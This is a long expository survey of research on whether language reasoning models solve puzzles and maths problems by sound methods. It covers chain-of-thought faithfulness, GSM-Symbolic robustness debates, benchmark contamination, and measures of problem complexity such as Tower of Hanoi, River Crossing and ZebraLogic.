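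The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind roughly 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is an extreme assumption, but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported 27% against 7%. The comparison also mixes two formats, since people saw coloured squares and models received digits. People looking at colours would not think to sort them by their code numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw digits. A model's approach to a given puzzle can also change between runs. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category on all three runs only about 55% of the time. They did not test any newer models.

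With images, by contrast, grading only the answers would have underestimated how often the models understood the puzzle. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they misjudged its size.

In more than 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid matched the model's stated rule. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the model found the grid, but it could still have found the grid another way and then written a rule to fit it.

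### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The same doubt applies to the chain of thought, because two kinds of experiment suggest that it often isn't a record of how the model got its answer.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from 500,000 mazes paired with correct paths. Others also saw, before each path, a trace of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes to find it. A third group saw shuffled traces, so each maze came with the trace for an unrelated maze, followed by its own correct path. On new mazes of the same type, models trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those trained on correct traces and 83.3% for those trained on shuffled traces. In a second set of models, tested on a type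 of maze they had not seen in training, the success rate was 62.1% for those trained on correct traces and 95.4% for those trained on shuffled ones.

A* follows exact rules, so a program could also check the traces that the models wrote. On familiar mazes, when a model trained on correct traces got the path right, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. In a separate experiment with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 16.2% of the paths were right, and barely half of those followed a valid trace.

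Surprisingly, irrelevant text can help, possibly because the extra tokens give the model more room to compute. The models were tiny, but the researchers got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can improve answers without describing how the model finds them. It doesn't show how often this happens in large models, and nobody trains commercial models on deliberately shuffled reasoning.

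In arithmetic, at least some of the written text seems to matter. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that stripping out everything except numbers and symbols had little effect on performance, and concludes that the chain mainly stores intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly proposes that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and may do so without meaning what they mean in English. When a model works out 348 × 276, for example, it may need the intermediate result 69,600 but not the sentence around it.

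Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps in much larger models. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. The score for a step $s$ is the average size of the two changes:

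$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two changes, 0.02 and 0.30, which is 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

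The rest of the chain did matter. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its chains, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. A reader can't tell from the text which steps the answer depended on. Many MATH problems are easy for current models, which may need little written reasoning to answer some of them, so the share of decorative steps could be lower on harder problems.

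### Does the reason matter if the answer is right?

Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the puzzle study, and Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the maze experiments, both accept that reasoning models work. In interviews for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, they maintain that it still matters how. Kambhampati suspects that the models do "approximate retrieval", which lies somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning, and that the intermediate tokens help mainly by jogging the model's memory. In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati's group objects to calling those tokens thoughts, or treating their number as a measure of effort. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust the models, including outside fields where answers are easy to verify. Their case comes down to something like this:

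1. If nobody can check a new answer, the main reason to believe it is the model's record on answers that people could check.
2. That record is a good guide only if the method behind the earlier answers also works on the new problem.
3. Neither a correct answer nor a plausible chain of thought reliably reveals the method.
4. So a good record may justify less trust on uncheckable problems than it appears to.

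The third premise is easy to overstate, because a long run of correct answers to new and varied problems can rule out most narrow methods, as the likelihood ratios showed.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Mathematicians can check such a proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. Waiting for a theory of how the model works would only have delayed the result. Mitchell's comparison with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, also supports this view, because AlphaFold is useful even though nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. Bubeck also rejects the idea that the reasoning is a sham, and told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons "like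 a human would".

When a reliable checker exists, the two sides hardly disagree about whether to accept an answer. Asked about the unit distance result, Kambhampati said that "we are in wondrous times". The two sides disagree about questions like whether a treatment suits a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, where no program can test the advice and the outcome may come too late to help. Bubeck's argument is of little use there because it depends on verifying the results. The puzzle study gives a rough idea of how much faulty reasoning could matter. If every unintended or incorrect rule failed on a fresh grid and every intended one worked, o3's score would drop from 75.6% to about 55%.

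If a model reliably labelled its guesses, users would have some warning even without a checker, which would narrow the disagreement. GPT-6.1 Sol's record of labelling its wrong answers as guesses is encouraging, but Dekoninck and colleagues could establish it only on problems whose answers they already knew.

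## Whether a correct answer survives new numbers and new wording

A model may reach the right answer by a method that works only on that problem, and its written steps don't always reveal this. Researchers can look for such methods by changing the problem slightly and asking again. In 2024 a team at Apple did this with school word problems, saw scores fall, and suggested that language models imitate reasoning without doing it. Other researchers have since found different explanations for much of the drop.

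### What makes a variant fair

The variants change a problem's numbers or wording but can still be solved by the same method. When a model does worse on them, we can attribute the drop to its method only if the variants are no harder than the original, because even a model with a sound method makes more mistakes on harder arithmetic. Each variant also needs one clear answer, or the grader may reject an answer based on a reasonable reading of the question.

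Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, the Apple paper, use a problem about fruit. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. There are several ways to change this problem (only the irrelevant clause below comes from the paper):

| Change | Example | Correct answer | What it tests |
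|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Oliver becomes Mei, and the kiwis become plums | 190 | Whether the answer depends on familiar wording |
| Numbers | 37 on Friday and 62 on Saturday | 173 | Whether the model calculates the answer or recalls it |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 | Whether the model uses only what the question needs |
| Key condition | On Sunday he picks enough to double his total | 204 | Whether the model notices that the old method no longer works |

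The problem with the changed condition is not a variant in the strict sense, because the old method gives 190, which is now wrong.

### Test questions in the training data

Most of this research starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems require only basic arithmetic. Anyone can download them, so copies can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

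Suppose a model has memorised a share $s$ of the test items and solves any other item with probability $p$. Its score and its advantage over fresh items are

$$S = s + (1-s)\,p, \qquad S - p = s\,(1-p)$$

If a model has memorised a quarter of the test items and solves 70% of fresh ones, it scores 77.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. If it solves 97% of fresh ones, the same amount of memorisation adds only 0.75 points.

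Measuring the gap requires new problems that are as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, all written by people without help from language models. The team matched the number of steps to GSM8K and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older models, trained on text from before GSM8K existed, each scored about the same on both sets.

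Even with differences in difficulty ruled out as far as possible, the worst models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had this gap at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But a model with a gap could still solve problems it had never seen. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still got more than half of them right.

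The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had been more careful with the training data. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula fits this explanation. A model that solves 95% of fresh items can gain at most five points from memorising, so it hardly needs the memorised answers, and the lack of a gap doesn't show that its training data were clean.

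### The argument from GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated their new items automatically. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 items. They gave these to 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt, and had the models write out their working. They also made a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains an irrelevant clause like the one about small kiwis. Some of the results, in percent:

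| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Scores changed less when the researchers replaced only the names than when they replaced the numbers. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants. Gemma2-9b scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

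From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. The same method solves a problem and all its variants.
2. A model that understood the method would therefore solve every variant of any problem it can solve.
3. The models solved fewer variants than originals, and far fewer when the problem contained an irrelevant clause.
4. So the models probably don't reason, and instead imitate solution steps from their training text.

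### How much of the drop is real

Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). The score on the originals is based on only 100 items, so Phi-3.5-mini's 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the variants. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

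Even some of those four results are doubtful, because the Apple table seems to contain copying errors. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b, the model that seemed to improve, also has the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version.

A drop can still be real without being statistically significant. With 100 originals, a test like this would miss a true drop of six points more than half the time. When Ivanova and colleagues compared several models together, they found weak evidence that models do worse on the variants.

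Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a better method, a statistical model that accounts for which problem each variant came from, so that differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the effect. Eight of the 20 had a significant drop. That is a larger share than three of 25 but still a minority, although the proposed explanation was meant to apply to language models in general.

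The variants were also harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The template for this problem draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it could never produce the original. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate the effect of the larger numbers. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If the other templates are similar, this 4.5-point difference would account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

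Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the arithmetic was still easy for these models. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight. Larger numbers explain some models' drops much better than others. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers, and when they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic. But for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models had relied on patterns from the training data.

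### Whether a reasoner would ever fail a variant

In a reply to their critics, Mirzadeh and colleagues also object to the statistics. They argue that anyone who truly understood a question would get it right every time, so changing a name should never change the result. If that is correct, any variation counts against the models. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

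Most of the models tested ran at temperature 0, so if a model solved the problem about Oliver and failed the same problem about Mei, the new name probably caused the failure. But even a rounding difference can change the response at temperature 0, so a new name may have much the same effect as another random draw. In that case, the failure would be evidence about the model's reliability, not about whether it has a general method.

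To tell instability apart from a loss of accuracy, we need to count changes in both directions. If 5% of a model's answers change from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the model is unstable but no less accurate on the new versions. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, changes names and number formats, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". It counts changes in one direction, defining a "flip" as a correct answer to the original and a wrong answer to the rewritten version. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. About 1.8% of answers changed from right to wrong, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so roughly 0.5% must have changed from wrong to right. Letting the model use code did not make it more robust.

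People make mistakes on easy problems too. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any pupils. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question without tools. At least three of the four solved each question that was kept. On those questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every miss to human error. On one candidate question, about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

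Human errors aren't all random either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people retried simple questions they had answered wrongly, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces it and then turns right. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, though the consistency varied by question type. Neither study measured how often irrelevant clauses mislead people.

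The claim that a reasoner would solve every variant is therefore too strong. It seems reasonable, though, to expect someone with a general method to do about as well on fair variants as on repeated attempts at the original. This weaker claim is harder to test because it requires several attempts at both. A 60-point drop would still be evidence that a model lacks a general method.

### Irrelevant clauses

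The results with irrelevant clauses are much harder to explain away, because neither sampling error nor larger numbers could account for GPT-4o's drop from 94.9% to 63.1%. Ivanova and colleagues confirm in their ICLR Blogposts article that all 25 models did significantly worse on these items. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same problem, none of which contained the clause. Most models still did badly, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

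Some items may not have had a single clear answer. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, while a literal reading gives 190. But people rarely mention a detail for no reason, so a solver might guess that the small kiwis weren't supposed to count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an article on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of this explanation. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 of the GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117. On the full set, the accuracy of the tested models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper. On the 117 filtered items, it fell by at most two points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

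The article presents this as evidence that the old findings no longer describe the best models. But it tested the version of GPT-4o available in 2024, which also did well on the filtered items, so progress since then can't be the main explanation. The kind of clause seems to matter more.

However, the filter removed clauses that might tempt a solver, including one about last month's sale price, and a test of distraction needs such clauses. For example, in one of Apple's own problems, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. The question seems unambiguous, because it gives today's prices and is about what Liam should pay today.

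A second auditor model judged 36% of the clauses irrelevant, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two often disagreed on individual items. The drop was still close to zero on the items that either auditor kept. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that large models, including one from 2024, can ignore a clause that plainly has no bearing on the answer. Nobody can tell how many of Apple's items were ambiguous without seeing them.

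Smaller models have more trouble. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) describes a test in Bangla that added irrelevant but plausible details to word problems. Models with 3 to 12 billion parameters lost up to 41 points. Those specialised for reasoning lost 14 to 20, even though they used about five times as many tokens.

### Harder problems and changed conditions

School word problems are now too easy to show much about the best models. On Humanity's First Exam, where models still fail some easy questions, the 12 best models did about as well on the originals as on the variants. Newer tests of rewording therefore often use harder mathematics. JaggedBench (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, rewrites competition-level problems, according to Kelly and colleagues.

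Rewording still matters when the mathematics is hard. *FormInv* (2026) reports results for nine models on two sets of theorems. On the easier set, where accuracy was between 86% and 96%, training for reasoning made no systematic difference to how consistent models were under rewording. On the harder set, where accuracy was between 38% and 81%, all nine models had an inconsistency score of at least 17%, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent. Some inconsistency is inevitable at this level of accuracy, because a model with a 0.6 probability of success gives one right and one wrong answer in 48% of pairs of attempts, even with identical wording.

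The result also depends on how researchers choose the variants. Hou, Xiao and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, built a system that keeps rewriting a problem, checking that the meaning stays the same, until the model fails. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but because the system searches for failures, the failure rate on its variants is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording makes a model fail.

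Looking only at the worst result has a similar effect. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts with problems that a model always solves and tries seven kinds of rewrite, including new names, typing errors and irrelevant details. If accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any kind, the model's success on that problem counts as "spurious". Suppose the model gets ten attempts at each kind and is right 90% of the time on every kind. Each kind has a 7% chance of producing seven or fewer correct answers, so about 40% of the problems would be labelled spurious by chance.

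A model may have learned a real method well enough to handle any numbers but still apply it where it doesn't belong. Testing for this requires changing a key condition of the problem, not just its wording. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) does this with problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Each problem has a simple modification, which the original method still solves, and a hard one, which looks similar but needs a different method. A model that relies on a shortcut can pass the simple version and fail the hard one.

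A lower score on the hard versions is difficult to interpret, though, because those versions also require more advanced skills. The wrong answers are more informative. If a model answers 190 when Oliver doubles his total, it has probably used the old method, whereas 214 would suggest an arithmetic error.

Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers of 18 recent models by type of error. It attributed about 8% of them to the tested model solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail. These errors made up less than 1% of all attempts. But most of the exam's questions don't resemble a well-known puzzle, so the rate on altered puzzles could be much higher.

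## What makes a problem long and what makes it complex

A fair variant is about as hard as the original problem. Researchers also make problems bigger to find out where a model starts to fail. Problems can grow in several ways, and a model may handle one kind of growth but not another.

### Six measures of a problem

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. If we change "5 disks" to "10 disks" in the question, the *size of the input* grows by one character, while the *length* of the solution grows from 31 moves to 1,023.

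*Depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. In 348 × 276, nine people could work out the nine single-digit products at the same time, but each carry depends on the column to its right. Depth can be far smaller than length. For example, any of the tower's moves can be worked out without working out the earlier ones. The disk that moves on move 12 depends on how many times 12 can be halved before the result is odd. The answer is twice, so it is the third-smallest disk (no halvings would mean the smallest). Each disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction, so a similar calculation shows where it starts and lands.

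The *branching factor* is the number of options at each step, and the *search space* is the set of candidates a solver might have to consider. A lock with four ten-digit dials has a branching factor of 10 and a search space of 10,000 codes. *Human time* is how long a person typically needs to solve the problem. It lets researchers compare otherwise unrelated tasks, but it depends on what the person already knows.

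### Two puzzles that the measures rank differently

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which can't cross empty. An actor can't be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, the shortest solution takes 11 crossings. A two-seat boat can't get more than three pairs across. For boats with up to three seats, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the limit as $2k-1$ pairs, where $k$ is the number of seats.

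| | Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | River Crossing, 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 31 moves | 11 crossings |
| Options for the first move | 2 | 21 boatloads, 9 of them safe |
| Possible arrangements | 243 | 128, of which 44 are safe |

The tower has a longer solution than River Crossing but fewer options to consider. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the tower's difficulty entirely to the length of its solution, and rates River Crossing the hardest of its puzzles for language models because there are many possible boatloads to check.

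The Tower of Hanoi can also be solved by a simple rule. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction round the pegs. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A solver who knows this rule never has to choose between moves. This is presumably why Lawsen (*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) gives the puzzle a branching factor of 1, although up to three moves are legal at any time. Lawsen concludes that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty.

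Solving River Crossing requires a move that looks like a step in the wrong direction. The obvious rule, sending two people over and one back with the boat, works for only the first five crossings, which leave two complete pairs on the far side. Nobody can then safely return alone. The only safe moves are to undo the previous crossing or to send a whole pair back, so the solver has to send the pair.

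It is less clear that River Crossing involves more searching. The tower has more arrangements, and a computer could check all of them in either puzzle almost instantly. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs. They doubt that the branching factor explains this, because branching makes a big difference only in large puzzles. They suspect instead that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. A solver that knows the rule can follow it instead of searching, but none of the six measures captures this familiarity directly.

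Complexity also depends on what kind of solution is required. Lawsen notes that in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a fast method finds a nearly shortest solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. No known method solves every NP-hard problem without the time growing extremely fast as the problem gets bigger.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Each layer can process many tokens in parallel. A single pass through the layers, which produces one token, can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

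*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs about what transformers can compute. Under realistic limits on numerical precision, a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of simple logic gates and majority gates can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

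Some easy-looking problems probably lie outside this class. One is deciding whether a list of one-way roads contains a route from one town to another, an example that also appears in *Let Me Think!* (2025). Another is following a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. Both have simple step-by-step solutions, but a model with a fixed number of layers runs out of steps when the list is long enough. Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of the input's length.

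Writing out steps removes the limit on depth, because each written token passes through all the layers again and the computation can continue from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. In the road problem, the model can write down the towns it has reached and then look for roads leading out of them.

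Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much text this takes. The third column below ignores constant factors:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What they add | For 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $\log n$ | Very little | about 10 |
| $n$ | Tracking problems such as the cups | 1,000 |
| $n^2$ | The road problem | 1,000,000 |
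| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | depends on the power |

Even a limit that grows as a fixed power of the input's length is too small for some puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the full list of moves eventually exceeds any such limit.

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the best possible settings, on inputs of any length. They don't show that training will find those settings, and some assume an idealised version of the network. Still, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), an experimental study of nine models, reports that step-by-step working can help with all the tasks it tested, from mathematics to calendar planning.

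Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long people take to do tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate without writing any steps. This length of time has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks, where models could write out their reasoning and the doubling time was 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Some of the difference in growth rates could arise because the two studies used different tasks.

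### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured depth directly by drawing calculations as graphs. Each point is a value, with arrows to the values that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. The next layer holds 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. Then 63 splits into the digit 3 and the carry 6, the carry is added to 28 to make 34, and 34 and 3 form the answer, 343. The graph has nine values and a depth of 4. Dividing the number of values by the depth gives an average parallelism of 2.25, a rough measure of how much the solver has to handle at once. These numbers are specific to the school method, and another way of multiplying would have a different graph.

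GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the numbers got longer, and also fell as average parallelism increased. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out steps.

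Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments they have seen before. When a model got a new problem right, the partial calculations it needed had appeared in the training data much more often than when it got one wrong. Errors in the models' intermediate steps also support this argument. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the steps.

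The models had failed to learn a method that a transformer could carry out. Dziri and colleagues point out that all their tasks are within what transformers can express in theory, so the limits of a single pass can't explain these failures. The paper's suggestion that this might be an inherent limitation now looks too strong, because GPT-5 did very well on long multiplications with maximal reasoning in tests by Kreitner and colleagues. It did badly with minimal reasoning, so the older finding still fits models that write little.

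### Logic-grid puzzles

A logic-grid puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" or "the person who likes milk is Eric". The solver has to work out who lives where, what each person drinks and so on. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, there are $(N!)^M$ ways to fill in the grid before considering the clues. This number depends on the grid's shape as well as its size. A 12-cell grid has 64 possible fillings with two houses and six attributes, but 518,400 with six houses and two attributes.

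Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of these puzzles, with two to six houses and two to six attributes. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right. Some of their results, in percent, by the size of the search space:

| Model | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
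| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

Making the model larger helped with small puzzles but hardly at all with large ones. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, did far better on the large ones, though the figures for o1 are the best of three runs and so somewhat overstate its typical performance.

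The size of the search space can overstate a puzzle's difficulty, because a few direct clues may settle a large grid without trial and error. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran each puzzle through Z3, a conventional logic solver, and counted how often it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. Most models struggled once this count passed 20. Neither measure completely isolates search, since larger grids usually also have more clues to read and more cells to fill.

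Theory suggests that the largest puzzles will stay hard for any method. Logic-grid puzzles are NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every large puzzle. The amount of reasoning text a model needs may therefore grow exponentially with the grid. At the sizes tested, though, training helps a lot. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used Z3 to reward models for each valid deduction that added something new. This raised accuracy on ZebraLogic by up to 49.7 points, and the result was up to 15.4 points higher than with the best training that rewarded only the final answer.

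### Sudden and gradual drops

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, claim that accuracy stays fairly stable as logical problems get more complex and then collapses, much as water freezes at a particular temperature. Their complexity score adds up the logical operators in a problem, such as "not", "or" and "if", with a weight for each kind, and the number of reasoning steps. They tested 16 models and sorted the problems into nine levels of complexity. Guessing would give 33.3%. Accuracy at five of the levels, in percent:

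| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 74.9 | 54.3 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93.3 | 90.2 | 69.7 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.0 | 87.4 | 70.1 | 59.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 71.8 | 48.1 | 46.9 |

Accuracy falls a long way, but for most of these models the fall is fairly gradual. Qwen3-14B comes closest to a collapse, losing 25 points between levels 6 and 7. GPT-4.1 Mini never loses more than 13 points from one level to the next, and both it and DeepSeek V3.1 still score well above guessing at the last level.

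The complexity score also predicts accuracy only slightly better than the number of reasoning steps does, with a correlation of −0.39 compared with −0.37. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 points on the least complex third of the scale but by less than one point on the most complex third. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and this pattern might not hold for larger models or those trained to reason at length.

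Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report abrupt drops in accuracy in newer models too, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Across nine kinds of puzzle, accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of complexity. They define the point of collapse as the level where accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point. They also expect a model that follows a real algorithm to get worse gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, though, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a solver with the right method and a small, constant error rate per move would seem to fail suddenly when we plot its accuracy against the number of disks.

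### Why the length of the output is a poor measure

The length of a solution is a property of the problem, but the length of a model's output also depends on how the attempt went, so output length is an unreliable measure of the problem. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution to the five-disk tower is about 310 tokens long and the solution to River Crossing about 110. But a model that has to search for the 11 crossings may write thousands of tokens before it gives them.

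Hard problems make models write more, and they also make them fail more. In ZebraLogic, o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens for each contradiction that Z3 ran into, up to about 20 contradictions. It also wrote more when it got a puzzle wrong than when it got one right. So accuracy will usually be lower for longer outputs, even if writing more does no harm. In this made-up example, it actually helps:

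| | Short outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard items | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
| All items | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | 51 of 100 correct (51%) |

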